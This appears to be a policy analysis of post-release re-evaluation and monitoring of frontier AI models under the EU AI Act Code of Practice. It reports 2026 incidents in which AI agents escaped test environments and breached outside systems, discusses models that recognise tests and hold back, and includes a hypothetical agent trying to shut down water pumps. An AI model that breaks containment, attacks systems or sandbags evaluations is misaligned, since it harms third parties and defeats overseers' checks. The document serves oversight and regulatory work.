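With both methods, the scheduled tests find what the triggers miss:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 months

The true figure for both is slightly lower, because a scheduled test will sometimes find a problem before its trigger does.

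The averages for dates and triggers are close only because of the numbers chosen. Triggers alone would do better than dates if they caught more than 75% of problems, or if the model stayed on sale for less than about 15 months. Withdrawing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, does not end the danger, so the problems that triggers miss could last indefinitely. The averages also do not show the worst case, which is six months with dates and the full 18 months with triggers alone.

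Of all the figures, the share of problems that triggers catch is the easiest for a provider to influence and the hardest for a regulator to verify. The table shows how many months problems go undetected on average for different shares. With re-evaluation on fixed dates alone, the average is always 3.0 months.

| Share caught by triggers | Triggers alone | Triggers and six-monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
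| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Triggers look better if the scheduled tests are weak. If each test has only an independent 50% chance of finding a problem, the average with scheduled tests alone rises from 3.0 to 5.5 months. Triggers alone would still average 3.4 months, provided evaluators know from the original warning what to look for. Using both would average about 2.4 months.

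### The cost of false alarms

Triggers also cause some unnecessary tests. If a monitoring signal gives a false alarm in 2% of weeks, it will give about one false alarm a year (52 × 0.02). In the invented example used for the interval formula, a dangerous change arose once every two years. Triggers that caught 70% of such changes would give 0.35 genuine alarms a year, so only about one alarm in four would be real. After investigating three false alarms, staff may not take the next alarm seriously.

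False alarms increase with the number of signals. Ten independent signals that each give about one false alarm a year would together give about ten, five times the number of tests on a half-yearly schedule. A rule should therefore limit false alarms for the whole set of signals. Keeping the total to about one a year would mean that each of the ten could give a false alarm in only 0.2% of weeks. However, making signals less sensitive also makes them miss more real problems.

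A provider can save money by running a short test after each alarm, and a full test only if the short one doesn't dismiss the alarm. In the same invented example, a full test costs $2 million and a short one $200,000. Testing ten models every six months would cost $40 million a year. With triggers alone and one signal per model, the provider would face about 14 alarms a year, and running a full test after every alarm would cost about $28 million. If a short test came first and correctly dismissed every false alarm, the total would fall to about $10 million. But the short test has to cover the risk behind the alarm, so an alarm about biological weapons needs a biology test even if the standard short test covers only hacking.

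### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. Four of these cases roughly test the assumption that triggers work within a month.

| Incident | When it happened | When the provider knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | US government told on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July |
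| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Gemini breach | May | By September | September |

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of its agent's intrusion there between six and eleven weeks after the event and told the government after 12 weeks. Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, ten days passed before it told the government, twice what the EU Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. (The Code would not necessarily cover an intrusion into a US government site.)

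The breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was discovered much more quickly, and by Hugging Face itself. The company announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The Next Web reports that Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had at first assumed a leading AI lab was behind the attack because of its sophistication.

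The other two cases took longer to become public. The Anthropic case came out three to four months after the earliest breach, and the Google Gemini case after three to five months. Both companies may have known well before then, so these figures are upper limits on the time to discovery. A reporting rule should require separate dates for the event, its discovery and its disclosure, because slow detection and slow disclosure need different remedies.

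An average of one month for triggers looks optimistic. If they took three months instead, the average undetected time in the earlier comparison would rise to about 4.6 months with triggers alone and 2.5 with both methods. Adding triggers to a six-month schedule would then cut that time by only half a month. Four cases are too few to estimate an average, and they probably understate it, since the table omits incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

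A trigger that applies only to incidents with "a model on the market" might not cover any of these cases. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones undergoing a cyber evaluation. Engadget includes intrusions into government websites among the cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped testing safeguards. Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests, and they involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The dates alone do not show whether a released version of Gemini was involved.

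It is disputed whether EU law covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that testing is exempt, but that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, despite the Act's exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

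The official's interpretation would cover an escape that affects the EU market, but not a near miss that stays inside the laboratory. A drafter can avoid the dispute by applying the duty to released models. The Code's list of grounds includes incidents and near misses involving "the model or a similar model". If an internal model escapes its test environment, the provider would then have to check whether its released models tend to do the same. The drafter still has to define "similar", for example as sharing the same base model or safety training, because otherwise a provider could argue that an experimental version was too different to count.

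### Providers that do not look

The main objection to triggers is that a provider that does not look for problems will not find any. The "reasonable grounds" standard makes this worse, because a provider with no information has no grounds to re-evaluate. Monitoring and the re-evaluations it makes necessary both cost money, so providers have a financial incentive to monitor less. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised, and list the lack of incentives for it as an open problem.

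The Code makes monitoring compulsory, but it requires only "appropriate" monitoring and lists methods only as examples. A stricter rule would start the duty to re-evaluate on the day a diligent provider would have noticed the problem, so that providers could not delay re-evaluation by failing to monitor properly. Inspectors would need records of what the model did to establish that day, so the rule would also have to require providers to keep their logs.

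Outsiders can supply information the provider lacks or would prefer not to have. The best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, which the company noticed and announced within days. But Delangue suspected a leading lab without identifying the model, and OpenAI had to make the connection itself. Outsiders also cannot see a near miss inside a company's systems.

Regulators can ask questions that a provider has not asked itself. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and, according to Mondaq, issued its first formal requests on 29 August. Some of these concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. In October, the Office asked about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, states that the Office considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntarily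 disclosed documents insufficient.

The scientific panel contributed to these questions after a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every time a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments as a result. To answer, a company has to search its own records, which a provider trying to avoid triggering a re-evaluation would not do.

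The AI Office sent these questions about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, partly because it had no enforcement powers until August. The questions also went to companies that had already disclosed incidents. The AI Office would have had much less to ask a provider that had disclosed nothing. Routine requests about monitoring, like those in August, avoid this problem because they do not depend on a known incident.

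Regulators can also treat a lack of alarms as suspicious. If a provider runs ten independent signals, each with a 2% weekly rate of false alarms, the chance of a whole year without an alarm is less than 1 in 30,000. A provider that reports none has probably switched signals off, made them less sensitive or failed to report alarms. With only one signal, the chance is 35%, so a year without alarms would not be suspicious. For this check to work, providers have to report every alarm, including those they dismissed as false.

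## Collecting the observations that triggers depend on

The information that triggers depend on is usually scattered across several companies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort it into three kinds:

- Integration and usage information covers which products contain a model, which industries have adopted it and how many requests it handles. The company that hosts the model on its servers usually has this.
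- Application usage information covers what people do with the model inside a product, such as screening job applications. The company that built the product usually has this.
- Impact and incident information covers effects on people and society, including accidents and near misses. Much of it comes from the people affected, through incident reports and surveys.

According to the paper, these kinds of information are most useful when someone links them. Suppose a hospital reports that an AI product recommended a dangerous dose. The product's developer can look up the question and the answer, and the host can find out which version of the model responded and how many other hospitals use it. The provider needs all of this to decide whether to retest the model.

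### What a provider can collect

The provider's logs are its most detailed source. A log can contain the text of each request and answer, along with metadata such as the account, the model version, the tools used and the number of tokens. The provider can detect some changes in use from the metadata, without anyone reading a conversation. For example, it can see from token counts that a customer's agents, which used to run for ten minutes at a time, now run for ten hours.

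To find out what people are asking about, the provider has to analyse the text of their conversations, but its staff don't have to read them. Software can remove names and other identifying details, a model can write a short summary of each conversation, and another program can group similar summaries. Staff see only the groups and their sizes. The grouping program hides groups with very few users, because even a summary might identify someone.

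This kind of analysis suits gradual changes, such as hospitals coming to rely on a product, but it misses rare misuse because it hides small groups. If the minimum group size is 1,000 users, ten people seeking help with a biological weapon will not appear in the results. To find them, the provider needs a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a human reviewer.

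Someone also has to specify which kinds of misuse the classifier should detect. Ziosi and colleagues say that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A provider that has thought about hacking but not about election fraud may miss evidence of election fraud in its logs.

Reports from users and victims can cover what happened after the model answered, which the logs don't record. However, people who misuse a model rarely report themselves, and a victim may not know that AI was involved. Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws. They also encourage findings detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, provided the bounty covers dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards as well as ordinary software bugs.

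Searches of forums, code repositories and known malware can reveal a new harness or a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that nobody reported to the provider. But they find only what people publish or leave behind, often after the harm has begun. Outside researchers can also build their own datasets. Stein and colleagues mention WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. It can show how ordinary people use AI, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to agree to share their conversations.

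### What Measure 3.5 requires

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code published by the European Commission requires signatories to monitor their models after release, mainly to judge whether a model's risks may no longer be acceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. Signatories must also make their best efforts to gather information for forecasting when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. For example, if customers are getting much more out of a model than the testers did, the provider may need to forecast an earlier date.

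The measure lists eleven example methods. Five rely on people coming forward or being asked: user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and frequent dialogue with affected groups. The provider can also search repositories, malware, forums and social media, set up community evaluations and public leaderboards, and support independent research. The others use information the provider is well placed to collect: privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, records of breaches of its usage rules, and monitoring of what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning.

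Providers must take these examples into account, so an inspector could reasonably ask why a provider rejected a method. A firmer requirement applies to providers that use the model in their own products. They must monitor it there too, so a company that runs a chatbot could not limit its monitoring to business customers.

To identify serious incidents, providers must also review sources such as police reports, news stories, research papers and incident databases. The Code's drafters warned that information about the events leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of it. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the Medicare intrusion, so a company that deleted such logs after 30 days would have lost its record of the intrusion before discovering it.

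At the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office gave some guidance on analysing usage. The signatories set up the Taskforce, and the Office chairs it. According to the European Commission, the group is meant to help providers apply the Code consistently. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, dates the Office's report on the meeting to 3 August.

Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, summarises the report for techUK, a British technology trade association. The Office explained that usage analysis can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5. It said that evidence from real use contributes to several stages of risk assessment, and that it complements testing before release but does not replace it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives much the same account.

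The Code requires providers to use monitoring information when they identify a model's risks and when they estimate the probability and severity of harm. For example, if a provider designed a test on the assumption that attackers work alone for an hour, but finds in its logs that they run agents for days, it should change the test. Providers must also describe in the Model Report how people have used the model.

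Measure 3.5 already required signatories to keep monitoring before the meeting, although Digital Magazin took the meeting to mean that a provider can no longer meet the Commission's expectations by testing once. The Office added guidance on one monitoring method, usage analysis. Maiziere's wording, that usage analysis "can form part" of monitoring, does not make it compulsory.

The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, under which a provider might respond to a competitor's release of an unsafe model by matching it. The Office said providers could rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures. A provider would presumably have to gather evidence about its competitor's model as well as its own.

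Regulators also need to know what a provider does with an observation after collecting it. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to biological-risk findings hinders oversight. A provider could collect every signal listed in Measure 3.5 and still miss a trigger if no alert reached anyone with the authority to order a test.

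Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first questions about monitoring to Monday 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which seems less likely because it is a Saturday.

### Free access for outside evaluators

Under Measure 3.5, providers must also give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to their models. The evaluators get the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Where available, they also get both versions' reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

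Testing versions of a model with few safeguards helps evaluators tell whether it lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. Reasoning traces can help show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, a tool broke, or it recognised the test and held back. Traces are imperfect evidence, since a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

The Code lets providers give evaluators access through an API (the interface that other companies' software uses to reach a model), on the provider's premises, on hardware the provider supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. Providers must also publish the criteria they use to select evaluators. An inspector can easily check whether the criteria exist, but the word "adequate" leaves unclear how many evaluators a provider should accept and how much access they need.

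Providers do not have to give this access for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to the same risk. A provider that relies on this exception must explain in its Model Report how the model and the "safe reference model" it is compared with meet the Code's criteria. The exception applies risk by risk, so evaluators might be entitled to free access for hacking tests but not for biology tests.

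The exception avoids repeated work on models that add little risk. But it relies on the provider's earlier assessment, so a mistake in that assessment can remove the outside access that might have exposed it. A drafter could reduce this problem by suspending the exception whenever an outsider submits a credible, reproducible finding about the model.

The Code also bars providers from using evaluators' results for anything except assessing and reducing systemic risk, and from training their models on the test inputs or outputs without permission. Such training could teach a model to refuse the exact questions in a test without changing how it responds to similar ones. Providers also may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, which include not deliberately disrupting the service and not using their findings to threaten anyone.

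A provider may delay publication of an evaluator's findings for up to 30 business days (about six weeks), or longer if publication would materially increase the risk. During that time, the provider knows about the problem but the public does not. A rule could require evaluators to send serious findings to the regulator in confidence on the day they tell the provider.

Stein and colleagues say that independent groups need funding as well as access, and warn that monitoring paid for by industry can be of low quality without the right incentives. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented it to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial,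 financial or operational influence, which makes it harder for providers to fund the work directly.

Access to a model also doesn't include the provider's usage logs. Evaluators who work inside the company might be able to see both. The AI Office has asked for expert input on such arrangements in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedded evaluations.

### How many conversations to examine

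A provider that cannot examine every conversation may take a random sample. If harmful use occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

Suppose harmful use occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations then has about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of containing at least one case. For a 95% chance, the provider needs a sample of about 30 million, which would contain about three cases on average. The table gives the chance for other sample sizes and rates.

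| Conversations sampled | One case in 1 million | One case in 10 million | One case in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 30 million | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 100 million | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

These figures assume that the provider recognises every case in the sample. If it recognises only half, it needs twice as many conversations.

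A sample with no cases is weak evidence that harmful use is absent. If a sample of 1 million conversations contains none, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 300 cases a day.

The same sample measures common uses very well. If 2% of conversations are about medicine, a random sample of 1 million will measure that share to within about 0.03 percentage points. A provider's published usage study can therefore be accurate about what most customers do and still be almost useless for detecting a rare danger.

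Triggers based on a change in the rate of misuse need even larger samples. Suppose a provider expects one case a month in its sample and plans to re-evaluate if the count doubles. It would find two or more cases in about 26% of months even if the rate had not changed. If it expected ten cases a month, a count of 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But at one case in 10 million conversations, an average of ten cases requires a monthly sample of 100 million. Even then, if the rate doubled, the count would reach 20 in only about half the months.

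The alternative is to run a classifier on every conversation. The same invented service would have ten harmful conversations a day. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the rest would produce nine real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If a second classifier removed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, reviewers would receive about 108 alerts a day, eight of them real, which a small team could manage.

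A provider that checks conversations one at a time can miss a harmful project split into many harmless-looking questions. To detect it, the provider has to look at an account's activity over weeks, which requires keeping records longer and intrudes further on privacy. Someone who spreads the questions across several accounts can still avoid detection unless the provider links the accounts through payment details or other metadata.

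### Where the provider cannot see

Even a very large sample excludes conversations that the provider never receives or does not keep. Stein and colleagues describe several ways a model can reach its users, and what the provider can see depends on which one is used.

| How people use the model | Who handles the requests | What the provider may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own product, such as ChatGPT | The provider | What users do with the answers |
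| Another company's product, such as Duolingo Max, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 | The product's developer and the provider | Who the users are and what they want to achieve |
| Another company's cloud, such as Mistral Large on Microsoft's Azure | The product's developer and the cloud company | Most requests, unless a contract gives access |
| An open-weight copy on rented servers | The product's developer and the cloud company | Nearly all use |
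| An open-weight copy on private hardware | Whoever runs it | Nearly all use |

Some business customers may insist that the provider delete each request and answer as soon as the model has responded. Filters can still block a dangerous request when it arrives, but if researchers discover a new form of misuse in June, the provider cannot search those customers' conversations from May. It can reduce this loss of information by keeping counts of blocked requests without the text. Anyone relying on a usage study should check whether it left out these customers, since people with something to hide have a reason to prefer accounts that keep no records.

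When another company's cloud serves the model, that company receives the requests, but its customers often expect it not to look at them. According to Stein and colleagues, the cloud company might still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring. The model's provider would have to negotiate for the results. The European Commission's safety chapter says that working with licensees and downstream companies may involve agreements to share safety information, but it applies only to providers, so it can't compel a cloud company to sign one. A provider has the most bargaining power before it licenses the model, and a rule could require it to make access to monitoring data a condition of the licence.

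When another company builds a product on a model, the model's provider may see the text of a request but not its purpose. A request to rank ten people by reliability might come from a recruiter, a landlord or a student practising statistics. The company that built the product knows which, and the provider could require it to report the general category of use and any serious complaints. If a few models screened job applications for many employers, these reports could also show that the same bias was affecting applicants to many of them.

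Special access programmes can create a further gap, even on the provider's own servers. GovAI notes that biological-risk evaluations have concentrated on standard releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which can materially change a model's risk. Providers should count these users separately, because a rise in misuse among a few hundred vetted researchers could go unnoticed in figures that also cover millions of ordinary customers.

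Open-weight models leave the largest gap in usage data. Cloud companies that run copies still handle this data, so a regulator could give them their own reporting duties. Stein and colleagues say that usage data is difficult to collect on a large scale when people run copies on their own machines, because these hosts are small and dispersed. Download counts roughly measure interest in a model but don't show what people use it for.

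Monitoring an open-weight model depends mainly on public sources, such as forums, published modified versions, and malware. It also depends on tests by outsiders, who can study the model without asking the provider. But a trigger based on the provider's usage logs will not prompt anyone to run those tests. This strengthens the case for re-evaluating open-weight models on fixed dates, with tests that include the most capable modified versions in circulation.

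### Privacy and safety

People discuss illnesses, legal problems and relationships with AI models, often believing that nobody else will read the conversation. Monitoring can betray that trust even if the provider never misuses what it learns. A large archive of conversations is also attractive to thieves, and police or advertisers may later want it for purposes unrelated to model safety. If users expect surveillance, some may stop asking for help they need.

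The safety argument for collecting usage data broadly is that one person's misuse of a frontier model could harm many others, and a small sample will probably miss it. Relying on volunteers does not solve this problem. Removing names protects privacy less than it seems to, because people often identify themselves through the details they give about their problem.

Much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy concerns who reads users' conversations and how long the provider keeps them. A provider can have a classifier check every conversation as it happens, record only counts of those it does not flag, and have trained staff read the flagged ones under supervision. This protects most users' privacy while still covering rare misuse. It fails when a danger is new, because the classifier will not flag it and the provider will have no text to search later.

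If providers kept all conversations for a limited period, they could look back at recent ones. OpenAI took at most eleven weeks to discover the Medicare intrusion, so a 90-day limit would have covered that case, but not one that took four months to discover. A regulator could set such a limit, restrict searches to severe risks and require a log of every search. Customers that need strong confidentiality, such as hospitals and law firms, could keep the records themselves and search them when the provider or the regulator identified a new danger.

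Regulators can usually use aggregated data instead of the conversations themselves. Stein and colleagues point out that the UK's Office for National Statistics receives such data from payment companies, and suggest similar arrangements for AI. A provider could regularly report its total volume of requests, broken down by industry, region, type of use and access to tools. Companies may object that these figures would help their competitors. But Stein and colleagues also warn that commercial interests can conflict with public safety where governments have promised full confidentiality for monitoring data.

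## How the EU Code of Practice combines dates and triggers

The EU AI Act places binding safety duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its legal category for the most capable models. Article 55(1) requires providers to evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure (CSET, 2025). The article sets no interval for repeating an evaluation. The dates for re-evaluation come from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

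CSET says that signing the Code gives providers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a provider that follows the Code complies with the Act. Under the Code's own objectives, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, when a provider adheres to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the provider is following it. A signatory that misses a six-month update therefore weakens its main evidence of compliance, but does not automatically break the Act.

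### Signatories, non-signatories and older models

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on re-evaluation. Companies can opt out of individual chapters, and the list does not show whether any of the 21 opted out of the safety chapter. An April version had 28 signatories. By September, eight were gone from the list and one had joined, but none of the nine was a leading frontier developer. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

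Meta is not on the list of signatories, and CSET reported in 2025 that the company had said it would not sign. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. A provider without a six-month schedule would have to explain what it does instead. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers that don't sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. A company that avoids the fixed schedule by not signing could therefore face more frequent scrutiny, at times it cannot predict.

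The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. When the Code came out in July 2025, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the market, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the safety chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*. All three will be at least two years old by the 2027 deadline. Providers still selling them will need to have assessed their risks by then, but the six-month rule will probably not apply, because it covers only a provider's most capable models.

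### Five layers of review

The safety chapter has no single rule on re-evaluation. It combines several duties, some of which depend on dates and some on events.

| Duty | When it is due | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests (Measure 1.2) | At trigger points the provider chooses, which can be dates | Run short evaluations, such as automated ones |
| Reassessment on stated grounds (Measure 7.6) | Before a deliberate change reaches the market; otherwise within "a reasonable amount of time" | Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report |
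| Six-month update (Measure 7.6) | At least every six months, for the provider's most capable models | Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report |
| Framework review (Measure 1.3) | On stated grounds, or every 12 months if that is sooner | Check that the safety framework is adequate and that staff follow it |
| Incident report (Measure 9.3) | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | Send the AI Office an initial report |

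The lighter tests continue throughout a model's life. A provider can set trigger points for them based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power used to answer, or affordances (what the model's set-up lets it do, such as which tools it can operate). For example, it might run an automated test every month and another before raising the token limit. The provider must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, the standing document on how it manages severe risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

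These tests do not have to meet the standards of rigour and elicitation for full evaluations. If a lighter test, an incident or monitoring after release gives cause for concern, the provider must broaden or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protective measures and starts again. Every assessment must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

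The six-month update requires a full assessment, although Measure 7.6 describes it as a report to the AI Office. Measure 1.2 requires the assessment whenever the conditions in the "first and third paragraph" of Measure 7.6 apply, and the third paragraph contains the six-month rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists only two reasons to repeat the assessment after release, which match the first and third items in Measure 7.6's list of example grounds. It seems to confuse paragraphs with list items. A compliance officer who relied on this summary would overlook the six-month date and the grounds concerning near misses and better tests.

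Even a full assessment may include few new tests, because providers can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, and they initially decide which results qualify. Each updated report must include a changelog so the AI Office can see what changed. A drafter who wants new tests every six months, at least for the most severe risks, has to require them explicitly.

Each report must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months. If updates arrive on schedule, the AI Office always has a current plan and can later compare each plan with what the provider did.

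The 12-month review concerns the framework, so it does not require new tests of any model. The provider checks whether its procedures suit its current models and those it expects over the next year. It also has to list and explain any failures to follow the framework. The 12 months run from each model's release, but a provider that reviews its framework once a year will meet the deadline for all its models.

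Incident reporting also puts some pressure on providers to reassess a model. The initial report does not need a root cause analysis, but the provider must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved only once the provider has taken corrective measures, including measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so a provider that delays this work must keep reporting to the AI Office.

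### The five example grounds

Measure 7.6 gives five examples of reasonable grounds to believe that the case for a model's safety has been materially undermined:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in its Model Report as invalidating its safety case has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
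- People's use of the model, or its integration into other products, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred that involved the model or a similar one.
- Developments have cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations, materially improved evaluation methods, or otherwise suggested that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The list covers all the main ways a verdict can go out of date. For example, the ground on evaluation methods could apply to a provider that capped its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens before AISI showed how much a higher limit can reveal. That provider would have a reason to reassess even if it had not changed the model and nobody had misused it.

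Measure 7.6 covers near misses more broadly than Measure 1.3, the rule on framework reviews. Under Measure 1.3, an incident or near miss counts only if it is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6 treats any near miss as an example of reasonable grounds, without that condition. A provider could still argue that a trivial near miss did not "materially" undermine its safety case, but the wording favours a regulator who thinks it did.

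The Code's glossary defines a "similar model" as one that the provider, based on the information it has, assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. Under this definition, an internal model's escape might not count against a much less capable released model, even if both had the same safety training.

### Exceptions to the six-month update

A provider does not have to send the six-month update if the model has not changed since its last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. These exceptions do not affect the duty to reassess on reasonable grounds.

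The exception for unchanged models applies when capabilities, propensities and affordances are all the same as when the provider last reported. This seems sensible, since the provider would otherwise have to reassess a model with no obvious reason to expect a different result. But the exception still applies if the model's surroundings or the available tests have changed. The provider then has to reassess only if it notices one of the grounds for doing so, and a fixed date is meant to avoid relying on the provider to notice.

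The scope of the exception depends on what counts as an "affordance". An appendix on "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" lists tool access, human oversight, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders, but does not specify which are affordances and which are other sources. If the number of users is an affordance, hardly any successful model will count as unchanged after six months. Otherwise, a provider could leave a model unchanged for years without ever having to make a scheduled update.

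"Capabilities" is ambiguous too. A provider could take it to mean what the model can do as supplied, while a regulator could include whatever a skilled user can get the model to do. A file hash can prove that the parameters are identical, but not whether better tools now make the model more dangerous. A drafter could keep the six-month date for unchanged models but require less work, such as repeating only the tests for which better tools or methods have appeared. Under the current Code, a provider can do much the same by making a date one of its trigger points for lighter tests, but the Code does not require it to choose a date.

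The exception for a forthcoming model avoids a report that would soon be out of date. It may also free the provider's evaluators to work on the full assessment that the new model needs before release. However, customers may keep using the old model, and the new assessment mainly concerns the new one. The exception also depends on a forecast of the release date, and Measure 7.6 has no rule for delays. An amendment could make the postponed update due immediately if the new model is not on the market within the month.

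A model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm, compared with the reference model.
- The model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that adds no material risk.
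- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The six-month exception applies only if the model meets these conditions for every risk the provider has identified. The comparison must also use the same harness and token limits for both models. A provider's newest flagship will rarely qualify, because it normally scores higher than earlier models. The exception is more useful for a smaller or cheaper model released alongside it.

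A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. This makes it harder for a provider to increase risk gradually by comparing each version with the previous one. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without a full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The 2025 models are now too weak to serve as references for a new flagship, although they could still do so for a small model.

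If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. A serious incident involving the reference model could shorten that period. The glossary classes reference models as similar models, so such an incident would be a ground for promptly reassessing the models that relied on it.

Measure 7.6 does not require a provider to tell the AI Office that it is using an exception. If no update arrives, the Office cannot tell whether the model is unchanged, a replacement is coming, or the provider has missed the date. Providers must still record key decisions in their risk assessments and supply these records on request, and they must justify any use of the "similarly safe" category in the Model Report. A short notice on the due date, stating which exception applies and why, would take almost no effort and save the Office from having to ask.

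### A worked timeline

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 1 February and sends its Model Report to the AI Office the same day. The table shows what the Code requires over the following year.

| Date | Event | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Release | Full assessment and Model Report before release |
| 15 April | The provider lets the model control a web browser | Full assessment and updated report before customers get the tool |
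| 10 June | An agent running on the model tries to shut down a water company's pumps, but an engineer stops it in time | Reassessment and updated report within a reasonable time; no incident report |
| 1 August | Six months since release | Probably nothing |
| 20 August | A more capable model goes on sale | Full assessment and Model Report for the new model |
| 1 February | One year since release | Framework review by this date |

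The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so the provider should begin testing the browser tool by about the middle of March to be ready for the April change. It must let the AI Office see the updated report within five business days of approving it. The provider can postpone the report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable.

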